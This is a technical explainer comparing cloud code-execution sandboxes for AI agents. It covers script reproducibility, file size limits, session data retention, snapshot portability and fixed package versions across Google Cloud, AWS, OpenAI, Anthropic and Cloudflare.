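Cloudflare and Google Cloud let a developer's program send code directly to the sandbox, so the harness can run the final script exactly as the agent wrote it. With OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, a model sends the code. If the script fails, the model may correct it and try again, so that the result comes from a different script. Anthropic's responses include the commands Claude ran and their results, so the harness can check whether Claude changed the script.

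The data also has to fit within the service's size limits. Google Cloud limits the files in a Code Execution request and its response to 100 MB in total. AWS accepts files of up to 100 MB by direct upload and up to 5 GB through its S3 storage service. Google's managed agents can load up to 2 GB from Google's cloud storage. A dated copy that exceeds the limit would need a different service or a saved intermediate file.

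#### How long saved state remains usable

The time limits in the table don't guarantee that an old session will still work. AWS gives a 30-day retention period for session data but also says it cleans up the data when a session ends, so developers shouldn't count on recovering anything after the session ends. OpenAI advises developers to treat containers as temporary and keep their own copies of all data.

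Snapshots can preserve a session for longer, but they depend on the system that made them. Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots* describes snapshots that save files, installed libraries and memory, and can start several new sandboxes. Google Cloud can't restore a snapshot if the new sandbox has a different processor type, container image or runtime version. Upgrading the cluster that runs the sandboxes can also make an old snapshot unusable.

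A script with declared inputs doesn't depend on a snapshot, but it still needs the right packages. Google Cloud's Code Execution comes with fixed package versions, such as pandas 2.2.3, and developers can't install their own. If Google updates those versions, the same script may give a different result. Google Cloud also offers sandboxes that run a developer's own container image, which can keep the packages the same between the session and later clean runs.
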